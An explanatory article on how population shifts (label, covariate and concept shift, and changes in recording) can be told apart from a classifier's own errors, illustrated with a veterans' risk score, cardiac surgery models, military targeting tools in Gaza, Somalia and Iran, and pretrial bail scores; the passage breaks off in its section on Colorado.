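# How to tell a classifier's errors from changes in the population it classifies

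## What a performance figure depends on besides the model

A classifier is a rule or trained model that sorts cases into classes: patients into high and low risk, emails into spam and legitimate mail, essays into human-written and machine-written. Evaluators judge it by statistics that compare its output with the true classes, once those are known. Each statistic describes how the classifier performs on one population, meaning the people, texts or events it sorts in use. When the population changes, the statistics can change even if the classifier stays the same.

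The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) uses its Care Assessment Needs score to plan case management and report on quality of care. The score estimates the chance that a primary-care patient will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied one version of the score, with its coefficients fixed, to more than five million veterans a year from 2016 to 2020. They classed the tenth of veterans with the highest scores as high-risk. Of these high-risk veterans, 18.3% were hospitalized or died within 90 days in the 2016 group, compared with 14.3% in the 2020 group. The model was the same, but the outcome had become rarer among all veterans, falling from 3.8% in the 2016 group to 3.0% in the 2020 group.

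Per 10,000 veterans, correct flags fell from 182 to 142 and false alarms rose from 817 to 857. When a rule always flags a tenth of the population and there are fewer true cases to find, more of the flags go to people who stay well. Missed cases fell from 194 to 154, and the number of veterans correctly left unflagged rose from 8,805 to 8,845. This increase of 40 offset the loss of 40 correct flags, so the share of veterans classified correctly was 89.87% in both years.

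Kolla and colleagues describe the change as performance drift, a deterioration of the algorithm over time. Performance did deteriorate for the clinics, which had 18,288 additional false positives by the paper's estimate. Whether the model itself had become worse at classification is a separate question, and answering it requires some definitions.

### The measures and the arithmetic that links them

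In most classifiers, a model gives each case a score, often an estimated probability, and the classifier flags the cases that score above a threshold. The base rate is the share of the population that belongs to the class of interest. Sensitivity is the share of members of that class that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of non-members that it leaves unflagged, and the false positive rate is one minus specificity. Raising the threshold usually lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. Precision, which medical papers call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that belong to the class. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier sorts correctly.

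Two other measures concern the scores themselves. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of the patients to whom it assigns a 10% risk have the event. Discrimination is how well the model ranks cases, usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC, also called the c-statistic). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the class scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

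Sensitivity looks only at members and specificity only at non-members. Precision mixes the two groups, and therefore depends on their relative size:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Take a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and let it sort 10,000 cases from each of two populations.

| Per 10,000 cases | Base rate 20% | Base rate 2% |
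|---|---|---|
| True members | 2,000 | 200 |
| Members flagged | 1,800 | 180 |
| Non-members | 8,000 | 9,800 |
| Non-members flagged | 400 | 490 |
| Precision | 1,800 of 2,200 (82%) | 180 of 670 (27%) |
| Accuracy | 9,400 of 10,000 (94.0%) | 9,490 of 10,000 (94.9%) |

A flag is equally strong evidence of membership in both populations. The classifier flags 90% of members and 5% of non-members, so a flag multiplies the odds of membership by 18. At a base rate of 20%, the odds rise from 1 to 4 before the flag to 4.5 to 1 after it. At a base rate of 2%, they start at 1 to 49 and rise only to 18 to 49, which is still well below even.

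Accuracy, by contrast, rises as the class becomes rarer if specificity is higher than sensitivity, because more of the cases are of the kind that the classifier handles better. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* derives the relation accuracy = specificity + base rate × (sensitivity − specificity). At a base rate of 2%, a classifier that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate.

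The same arithmetic can hide a decline in the classifier's performance. Suppose the base rate rises from 20% to 30% while sensitivity drops to 84% and specificity to 92%. The classifier now misclassifies a larger share of both members and non-members, but its precision is still 82%, so an evaluator who tracked only precision would not notice the decline.

### Why sensitivity and specificity move as well

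Sensitivity and specificity, like precision, depend on the population as well as the model, because classes are seldom uniform. Sensitivity is an average over all the members of a class, and some members are harder to recognise than others. A spam filter might catch 98% of crude spam and 58% of the carefully written kind. If four-fifths of spam is crude, the filter's sensitivity is 90%. If the crude share falls to half, its sensitivity falls to 78%, although the filter treats each message exactly as before and the total amount of spam may be the same.

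Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect, or the effect of case mix, meaning the proportions of easy and hard, or low-risk and high-risk, cases in a population. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain it with a condition that doctors define by a cut-off on a continuous trait, such as blood glucose for diabetes. A test measures the trait with some error, so most of the people it misclassifies are close to the cut-off. In one of their simulations, the whole population moves towards lower values. The disease becomes rarer, and those who still have it tend to be only just above the cut-off, so sensitivity falls. Healthy people are now further below the cut-off on average, so specificity rises. Across the base rates they simulated, each measure varied by about 30%.

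This matters to anyone who applies a published figure in a new setting. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a family doctor who reads two reports on one test for bacterial infection. The first compared patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, two groups that are easy to tell apart, and reported a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. The second tested the general population and reported 72% and 92%. At the 10% base rate the doctor expects, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection on the first set of figures and 50% on the second. Correcting for the base rate alone would not close that gap. It is less certain how often the effect is large in practice. They cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a statistically significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity.

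Discrimination also changes from one population to another, because a model has less to rank patients by when they resemble one another. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* gives the example of the Wells score, a checklist for deep vein thrombosis that its developers built for outpatients. Among hospital inpatients, it ranked cases only slightly better than chance. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger comparison of 104 models of cardiovascular disease, whose median AUC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised the second figure to 0.68, so roughly a third of the apparent loss came from the new patients being more alike.

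### Three ways a population can change

A population has a joint distribution of features X, which the classifier can use, and true outcomes Y, which it tries to predict. One can split that distribution into the mix of features, P(X), and the chance of each outcome given the features, P(Y|X), or into the base rate, P(Y), and the mix of features within each class, P(X|Y). The usual names for population changes refer to these pieces, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes the same three kinds of change.

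In covariate shift, the distribution of the features, P(X), changes while P(Y|X), the probability of each outcome given the features, stays the same. In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) illustrates both with a model that predicts from demographic data whether a person has a job. The model was trained on data from West Virginia, and it was right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. Maryland might have more people from groups whose employment is hard to predict, which would be covariate shift. Or people with the same recorded characteristics might be more or less likely to have a job in Maryland, which would be concept shift. Reweighting the West Virginia data may help with covariate shift, while concept shift may require new data from Maryland or additional features.

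Label shift is a change in the base rate while P(X|Y) stays the same. The standard example is influenza, which far more people have in winter than in summer, though its symptoms are the same in both seasons. The table of 10,000 cases above also shows a label shift, since the classifier flags the same share of each class in both columns.

These kinds of shift can overlap. Label shift also changes P(Y|X), since a cough is more likely to be influenza in January than in July, but it counts as label shift because the features within each class keep the same distribution. Covariate shift usually changes the base rate, since a population with more elderly patients will have more deaths, so a change in the base rate does not prove that label shift has occurred.

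Knowing how the data arise can narrow the possibilities. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, ask whether the features cause the outcome or the outcome causes the features. A melanoma causes the skin's appearance in a photograph, so melanoma can become more or less common without changing how each class looks, and label shift is a natural assumption. When the outcome is an outline that a radiologist draws on a scan, the image comes first, so it is more natural to expect a change in the images or in the policy radiologists follow when drawing.

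A population can change in several ways at once. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, analyses the case in which a label shift and a covariate shift follow one another. The ratio of the new distribution to the old is then a product of two functions, one of the features and one of the outcome. Only covariate shift has occurred if the function of the outcome is constant, and only label shift has occurred if the function of the features is constant. An evaluator who has new features but no new outcomes cannot recover both functions without further assumptions.

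Heart surgery shows both concept shift and a change in the patients. EuroSCORE is a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after a cardiac operation. Van Calster and colleagues describe its record over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Apparently, surgeons were operating on riskier patients, and better care was keeping more of them alive. The AUC showed no systematic decline, so the model still ranked patients about as well as before, but its probabilities became far too high.

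The veterans' score shows a milder version of the same pattern. Its average prediction was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020, although the outcome became a fifth less common. A change in the mix of recorded features can hardly explain this on its own, because a well-calibrated model's predictions would then have fallen along with the outcome. Kolla and colleagues found marked shifts in 19 features, many related to clinic visits and hospital stays, but retraining the model without the features they had linked to the drift did not reduce it.

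### Who or what caused the change

Unlike these terms, a second distinction concerns the cause of a shift. An exogenous shift is a population change that would have happened without the classifier, and an endogenous shift is one that deploying the classifier caused. Much of the older literature considers only exogenous shifts. Castro and colleagues, for example, define dataset shift as a disagreement between distributions "due to exogenous factors". Research on performative prediction, which studies predictions that change the data they are about once deployed, concentrates on endogenous shifts. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, argue that real shifts are rarely purely exogenous or endogenous, and model the population as a mixture of a part that responds to the classifier and a part that drifts for outside reasons.

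The two distinctions cross. Each kind of shift can arise either way:

| | Exogenous | Endogenous |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Hospitals cancel routine surgery during a pandemic, and the remaining inpatients are sicker | A hospital discharges patients with low risk scores, and the remaining inpatients are sicker |
| Concept shift | Better anaesthesia lowers mortality among patients with the same risk factors | Doctors give extra care to patients with high risk scores, which lowers mortality among patients with the same risk factors |
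| Label shift | Influenza becomes rarer in spring | Clinics isolate patients whom a model flags as infectious, and influenza becomes rarer |

An evaluator could establish beyond doubt which distribution had moved and still be unable to say which column applied.

The timing of a change sometimes helps to identify its cause. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from a widely used model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, around each hospital's first COVID-19 case. Within three weeks of that case, there were 35% fewer inpatients than three weeks before it, but 43% more daily alerts. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Cancelled surgery and sicker patients account for the higher share, and both resulted from the pandemic, not the model. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's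 accuracy, so we cannot tell from their counts whether the additional alerts were mistaken.

The veterans' data are harder to interpret. Kolla and colleagues link the drift to the pandemic, but the largest drop in the outcome, from 3.89% to 3.13%, was among veterans scored in December 2019. Their 90-day period ended in March 2020, so the pandemic could have affected only the end of it. This version of the score had been in use since January 2019. If case management guided by the score kept some high-risk veterans out of hospital, then using the score caused part of the drop, and some of the apparent false positives were people the system had helped. This is conjecture, because the study compares years and has no group of similar veterans who received care without the score.

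### When only the recording has changed

The data about a population can also change while the population stays the same. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, describe a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If subscribers listen less, their recorded activity falls, and more of them will cancel. If a faulty database join fails to match some subscribers with their listening history, the system fills the gap with zeros. Recorded activity falls in the same way, but nobody has become more likely to leave.

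Mistaking a failed join for a genuine change in the population can make performance estimates inaccurate. Leest and colleagues simulated both situations and estimated the model's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, using a method that assumes the population has genuinely changed. The estimate was off by an average of 0.01 when behaviour had changed and 0.16 when the join had failed. In the second situation, assuming an unchanged F1 score would have given a smaller error, 0.09.

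Hospitals run into this regularly. The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, cites an intensive-care mortality model whose accuracy dropped suddenly when the hospital switched record-keeping software. It also reports that when US insurers and hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international disease codes, one in six diagnostic categories abruptly changed in prevalence by more than 20% in claims for more than 18 million adults. Where such codes define the outcome as well as the features, even the recorded base rate can change when the patients have not.

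A model may also have learned to rely on how the data were recorded. Van Calster and colleagues discuss one that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared cases with and without fractures, matched on patient characteristics and on details such as the scanner and the priority of the order, the AUC was 0.52, close to guessing. A hospital that bought new scanners could lose most of that model's performance even if its patients stayed the same.

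### The comparison behind the question

To judge whether a classifier has got worse, an evaluator therefore needs a reference population, with outcomes recorded in the same way, on which to compare the old and new figures. The evaluator also needs to know what the population would have been like on the same date if nobody had used the classifier. The population before the classifier was introduced is not a substitute, because other things would have changed since then. For the veterans' score, the 2016 group can serve as the reference, but nobody observed how many of the veterans flagged in December 2019 would have gone into hospital if their doctors had never seen a score.

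## War and displacement: targeting systems in Gaza and Somalia

Within days, war can change the population that a classifier sorts, and it makes the true outcomes harder to observe. The Israeli military has used several digital tools in the Gaza war that began with the Hamas-led attack on southern Israel on October 7, 2023. In September 2024, Human Rights Watch published an assessment of four of them, concluding that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. Its researchers used officials' statements, press reports, interviews and data that the military had apparently put online by mistake. They could not document when and where the military used each tool, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. Displacement is most relevant to two of the tools: a system that monitors whether civilians have left an area, and Lavender, which scores people by how likely they are to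 belong to an armed group.

### Counting civilians by their phones

On October 13, 2023, the Israeli military ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south within 24 hours. To monitor the evacuation, it used a map that divided Gaza into 620 blocks and coloured each one according to how many of its residents had left. The system located mobile phones, largely from the cell towers they could connect to. According to press reports, it tracked over one million phones, about the number of active subscriptions in Gaza before the war. Officers told journalists that this information helped determine what forces could do in an area and which weapons they would use.

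In effect, the tool classifies blocks as emptied or still inhabited, relying mainly on the number of phones it detects. It stops detecting a phone when the owner leaves the block, but also when the battery runs out or a tower stops working. Israel cut all power lines to Gaza, the only power station stopped running under the fuel blockade, and the fighting badly damaged the phone network.

In a hypothetical block, there were 1,000 phones before the war and 300 are still there. If 90% of those phones work, the system detects 270 and estimates that 73% of residents have left. If a power cut leaves only 30% working, it detects 90 and the estimate rises to 91%, although nobody else has left. A commander who treats any block above 90% as empty would then treat this one as empty. The music service in the previous section made the same kind of mistake when it recorded missing data as inactivity.

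The number of residents is uncertain too. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be operational data in the source code of the military's evacuation website. For each of the 620 blocks, the data included population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census, civilian movements, the presence of Israeli troops and the number of attacks. Human Rights Watch could not confirm where the data came from or how the military used them, though they resembled press descriptions of the monitoring system. Because the data included movements, the military may have corrected for some of the displacement. Without that correction, the old census would be most misleading in the south, where it would omit both a decade of population growth and the people arriving from the north.

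### Lavender and the meaning of a new phone

Lavender gives residents of Gaza a numerical score for suspected membership of an armed group, and officers reportedly set the threshold above which the military can mark someone as a target. Much of what outsiders know about the method comes from a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division. It described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology, positive-unlabelled learning.

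Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier on known members of a class and a much larger set of cases whose class nobody has recorded. The algorithm identifies features that distinguish the known members from the rest, then scores each unlabelled case by how closely it resembles the known members.

This makes a classifier hard to evaluate even in peacetime. The training data contain no confirmed non-members, so analysts cannot use them to measure directly how many civilians the tool wrongly flags. If the known members were a random sample of all members, the probability that a person with features *x* is on the known list would be *c* × P(member | *x*), where *c* is the share of members already known. A model can estimate that probability from the data, but converting it into a probability of membership requires *c*, which depends on the total number of members, and the data do not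 include that total. The known members are also unlikely to be a random sample, since intelligence services find some kinds of member more easily than others.

Nobody outside the military knows exactly which features Lavender uses. The best available clue is a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of Unit 8200, which describes a very similar "target machine." According to Human Rights Watch, the signs of militancy Sariel lists include being in a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses.

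In peacetime, frequent changes of phone and address might well distinguish people hiding from surveillance. During a war, civilians lose or break their phones, borrow other people's, and move each time the fighting approaches. The table below shows how this could make the sign less useful. All the figures are invented, and the base rate stays at 2%.

| Per 100,000 people (invented figures) | Before the war | During the war |
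|---|---|---|
| Members who show the sign | 800 of 2,000 (40%) | 1,400 of 2,000 (70%) |
| Others who show the sign | 1,960 of 98,000 (2%) | 58,800 of 98,000 (60%) |
| Chance that someone with the sign is a member | 800 of 2,760 (29%) | 1,400 of 60,200 (2%) |

The sign multiplies the odds of membership by 20 before the war but only by about 1.2 during it, when someone who shows the sign is barely more likely to be a member than anyone else. This change is concept shift, and it occurs without any change in the base rate.

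An evaluator who tested the sign only on known members could easily miss the problem, because it now picks out 70% of them instead of 40%, which would look like an improvement. That is also the easiest test to run on positive-unlabelled data, which contain no confirmed civilians.

Lavender presumably combines many features, so the failure of one need not ruin the score, and retraining on wartime data could reduce the weight given to phone changes. But the other features Sariel lists also depend on phones and contacts. Human Rights Watch notes that people in conflict zones may change numbers or devices in an emergency, which makes a phone an unreliable proxy for a person. If a phone passes to a relative or neighbour, the system may attribute the previous owner's history to the new one.

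### The reported 10% error rate

The best-known performance figure for Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation published by +972 Magazine and Local Call and based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to these sources, intelligence personnel manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the tool had marked and judged about 90% of them to be affiliated with Hamas. The sources said the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and that the tool had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people.

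An error rate of 10% in a sample of flagged people means that one in ten of them did not belong to the class, so precision was about 90%. Because the sample includes only flagged people, it cannot show what share of civilians the tool flags or how many members of the class it misses.

With 300 people in the sample, the sampling error would be about three percentage points either way, which matters less than how the reviewers decided who was affiliated. They had to rely on intelligence records, and if these came from the same surveillance that produced the scores, the tool and its reviewers could make the same mistakes. The meaning of "affiliated" could also vary. Abraham's sources said that the definition of a Hamas operative was sometimes broader, and that the tool then marked police officers and civil defence workers. A reviewer using the broader definition would count those classifications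 as correct. Human Rights Watch notes that, under the laws of war, a person is presumed to be a civilian.

The figure also applies to only one threshold. One of Abraham's sources said that when the officers ran short of targets, they attacked people with lower scores. Suppose 10,000 people score above the original threshold, and 1,000 of them are not members. Lowering the threshold adds another 10,000 people, and because their scores are lower, more of them will be non-members, say 4,000. The error rate for the whole list rises from 10% to 25%, although neither the model nor the population has changed. These figures are also invented, but one would expect the error rate to rise with any score that ranks people better than chance.

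Even at a fixed threshold, there is little reason to think the error rate stayed at 10% as the war continued. The scores reviewers checked in October 2023 probably rested mostly on behaviour from before the war, while later scores would increasingly reflect the behaviour of displaced people. Strikes would also change who was left to find. If the military attacked the people with the highest scores first, the people left would be those the tool had been less certain about. To learn the error rate for mid-2024, the military would have needed a new random sample of the people flagged then, and reviewers with evidence the tool had not used.

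The Israeli military has acknowledged a system like Lavender only in general terms, as a "database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". In reply to Abraham's reporting, it denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. If they do, the error rate that matters is the rate after their review, which could be much lower than 10%. But Abraham's sources said that the review often took about 20 seconds and mainly confirmed that the target was male. The Unit 8200 presentation is also hard to reconcile with the military's description, because it was about a tool that rates people and finds new suspects, though that might have been a different tool.

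### Somalia before and after Project Maven

Reporters have tried to assess another military system, Project Maven, from the outside, using counts of strikes and civilian deaths. Maven is a US Defense Department programme that, among other things, trains computer-vision models to detect people and vehicles in drone footage. Citing the journalist Katrina Manson, Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that the military introduced it at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. By then, US forces had been attacking armed groups in the country, including the Islamist insurgent group al-Shabaab, for over a decade.

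Shabibi's investigation, a joint project of the Intercept and the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The Intercept published it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The first three rows below give its figures, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row is derived from them.

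| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | Over 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The Intercept notes that a rise in strikes is consistent with Maven's goals, which include finding more targets and acting on them faster. If Maven did lead to more strikes, it could have increased civilian deaths without becoming any less accurate.

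The rise in the rate per strike is less certain. The published shares imply that civilians were harmed in about 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and at least 31 of the 153 later ones. Assuming strikes are independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time even if the risk per strike had not changed. The number of deaths per harmful strike fell slightly, from just under three to about two and a half.

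The US government had already changed its rules for strikes in Somalia. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated parts of the country an "area of active hostilities". Previously, the military had needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The Nation reports that commanders could now attack anyone they deemed a member of al-Shabaab. Before, that person also had to pose a threat to the United States. Fewer agencies had to vet an attack. The Intercept adds that officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes and that the military made more use of private contractors.

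Looser rules change the mix of strikes, because a military that no longer has to be nearly certain adds more doubtful strikes to the clearest ones. Suppose the old rules would again have led to 64 strikes, 9 of which harmed civilians, and the new rules added 89 strikes, each with a one-in-four risk of harming civilians. About 22 of the added strikes would harm civilians, for a total of 31 in 153, or about one in five. This would reproduce the reported change even if Maven had no effect. But the same totals could arise if the new rules had raised the risk further and Maven had partly offset it, or if Maven had misled analysts and the rules had mattered little.

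Space War's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* reports Amnesty International's finding that strikes surged in April 2017. A count by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, archived in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, shows that strikes in Yemen and Somalia more than tripled in Trump's first year in office. Nearly all of that year preceded Maven's arrival, so the "before" period combines about 15 months under the old rules with about nine under the new ones. Dividing the period in March 2017 could show whether the rate of civilian harm had already risen by that summer, in which case Maven could not have caused the rise. With only 64 strikes to divide, however, the answer might not be clear.

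The recording of deaths also changed. Airwars took over the Somalia records from the Bureau in spring 2019, during the "after" period, and its nine-month review found significantly more reports of civilian harm (Airwars, 2020). The review went back to 2007, so it may have treated both periods alike, but researchers can usually find more local reports of a recent strike than of an old one. The count also depends on which incidents Airwars includes. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) gave Airwars's minimum as 71 deaths for all the years since 2007. The 2026 investigation gives a minimum of 104 for four of those years, so Airwars must have added incidents since 2020 or used a broader definition.

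Official figures don't solve this problem. In its response to Amnesty, US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs the campaign, said that it had carried out 110 strikes since June 2017, killed more than 800 "terrorists" and harmed no civilians. The Intercept (2019) cites experts who think relaxed standards could be one reason why civilians died in US strikes and the military counted them as combatants.

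### What the detector detects

Civilian deaths are also a very indirect measure of a system like Maven. Its computer vision identifies objects such as vehicles, and people then decide what an object is and whether to attack it. In 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A passenger named Barakat, who said he was a farm worker on his way home, lost an arm, and two of his friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is accurate, the attack was a grave mistake even though Maven had correctly detected a vehicle.

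Maven's reported detection accuracy depends heavily on conditions. Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times put its accuracy at identifying objects at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Bot Mutiny, citing Manson's book, reports that the first generation of models scored below 30% in new terrain and at times below 10%. Nobody has published equivalent figures for Somalia. Developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of footage from Somalia, so it may have been one of the easier places for them, and the low figures for new terrain do not show that Maven performed badly there.

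Palantir took a leading role in Maven after Google left the project in 2018. Replying to questions from Airwars and the Intercept, a Palantir spokesperson called the company's technology critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The quoted reply contains no evidence about Somalia. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading of the data, but they do not show that Maven increased harm either. The Intercept acknowledges this, and says that establishing AI's role is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

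The military could settle much of the question with records it has not released. An evaluator would need to know which strikes used Maven, what it detected in each case, what the analysts concluded and which rules applied. Records of proposed strikes that commanders rejected would show whether the looser rules had let through more doubtful cases. The evaluator would also need investigations of civilian harm that all used the same method. They could then compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, but would need a suitable comparison group because commanders may have used Maven in harder cases. Even basic information about current strikes is becoming scarcer. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that AFRICOM stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

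### An out-of-date record in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary US military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers had set the target coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the school building as a military target.

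The building had once been part of an adjacent naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images show that a fence separated it from the base by 2016, and a play area was visible by 2017. A US analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). The main database still listed the building's old use, so any classifier that relied on it would have identified the school as a military site. An evaluator who checked the classifier's output against the same database would have counted that as correct.

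Accounts of AI's role in the strike have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explained that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites it had already identified. In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review. Despite its headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the review as finding that overreliance on AI was only one of several contributing causes, alongside flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staffing cuts.

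The overreliance was on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Some staff at US Central Command had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. Both accounts can be true. On the available evidence, some officers trusted AI to catch a mistake that was already in the database, but AI did not itself mistake the school for a base. Sources also told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to verify old intelligence again, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

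## Laws and policies that change who is classified and what is recorded

A reform's effect on a classifier is often no easier to trace than a war's, even though reforms usually start on a known date. Bail reform in the United States is an example. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial, and on what conditions. Traditionally, many defendants had to put up money, and those who could not pay stayed in jail. Over the past 15 years, many states and counties have restricted money bail, expanded services such as court reminders, and introduced scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or face a new arrest. These scores are based on data from the system that the other reforms were meant to change.

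### How developers build a pretrial score

Developers start with records of defendants whom judges released in the past, and note who missed a hearing or was arrested again. Defendants who stayed in jail had no chance to do either, so the developers have no outcomes for them. The developers then find the characteristics that best predict these outcomes, assign points to them, and sort the totals into risk categories.

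*Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool Validation Project* (Terranova and Ward, 2020) describes a typical assessment tool from 2012. Its developers examined 177 variables for 2,000 defendants in ten counties and kept 12 of the variables, including age at first arrest and whether the defendant had another case pending. In their data, 5% of defendants in the lowest of four categories missed a hearing, compared with 49% in the highest. When a judge learns that a new defendant is in the highest category, the 49% describes how similar people behaved under the old system.

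### Zombie predictions

In *Danger Ahead* (2018), Koepke and Robinson call such estimates "zombie predictions" because they revive old data after the bail system has changed. New York City, for example, planned a score based on data from 2009 to 2015, although citywide supervised release began only in March 2016. They argue that scores like this will systematically overestimate risk, because reminders and other services help people get to court, and wider release spares people time in jail, which can itself make a new arrest more likely. They cite a study of Harris County, Texas, which estimated that releasing 40,000 more defendants between 2008 and 2013 would have led to 1,600 fewer felonies and 2,400 fewer misdemeanours.

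The evidence that reminders reduce missed court hearings is fairly strong. In a New York City experiment that Koepke and Robinson cite, people received either no texts or texts seven days, three days and one day before their hearing. Simple texts reduced missed hearings by 21% and more informative ones by 26%. In a Nebraska experiment, postcards reduced them by up to 34%. In *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 5,709 public-defender clients to receive texts or not, and found that the texts also reduced incarceration.

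In Jefferson County, Colorado, 92% of defendants whom callers reached came to court, compared with 73% of those they did not reach. This comparison is less reliable, because people who answer the phone may be more likely to come to court anyway. Some defendants miss hearings because they cannot leave work or do not know how to get to court, so help with transport might have a similar effect.

### Three effects of one reform

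If judges start releasing more people with long criminal records, the mix of features in the released population changes. This is covariate shift, provided that the newly released people behave like previously released people with the same features.

When a reform leads judges to release more defendants, those newly released may be more likely to miss a hearing than defendants with the same score who were released before. For example, a judge choosing between two defendants with the same score may have released only the one whose family came to court to vouch for him. If the other was more likely to miss a hearing, then once judges release both, a larger share of released defendants with that score miss hearings, and the old estimate is too low. For the classifier this is concept shift, even though no individual behaves differently, and it counteracts the overestimate that Koepke and Robinson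 expect. They also cite Megan Stevenson's study of Kentucky, where a new score and other reforms barely increased releases, while missed hearings and pretrial crime went up.

Reminders change how people with the same features behave, which is the simplest form of concept shift. A reform can also change what counts as the outcome, for instance when a legislature redefines an offence or a court starts recording missed hearings differently. This also changes P(Y|X), so it looks like concept shift in the data, but only the meaning of Y is different.

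These effects can cancel out, as they do in the invented example below. Each row adds one change to the row above.

| Invented figures | Low scorers who miss a hearing | High scorers who miss a hearing | Everyone released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reform | 80 of 800 (10%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |
| Judges release more high scorers | 80 of 800 (10%) | 180 of 600 (30%) | 260 of 1,400 (19%) |
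| The court sends reminders | 60 of 800 (7.5%) | 135 of 600 (22.5%) | 195 of 1,400 (14%) |
| The court schedules more hearings | 80 of 800 (10%) | 180 of 600 (30%) | 260 of 1,400 (19%) |

In the third row, the overall rate returns to 14%, although the court now releases three times as many high scorers and each group misses fewer hearings. In the last row, the score's original estimates of 10% and 30% are exactly right again, but only because the extra hearings have offset the effect of the reminders.

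### Colorado after its reform

Colorado's bail reform became law in May 2013, seven months after the developers had finished the tool. Koepke and Robinson compare the original estimates with the share of defendants who later missed a hearing in Denver and in Mesa County:

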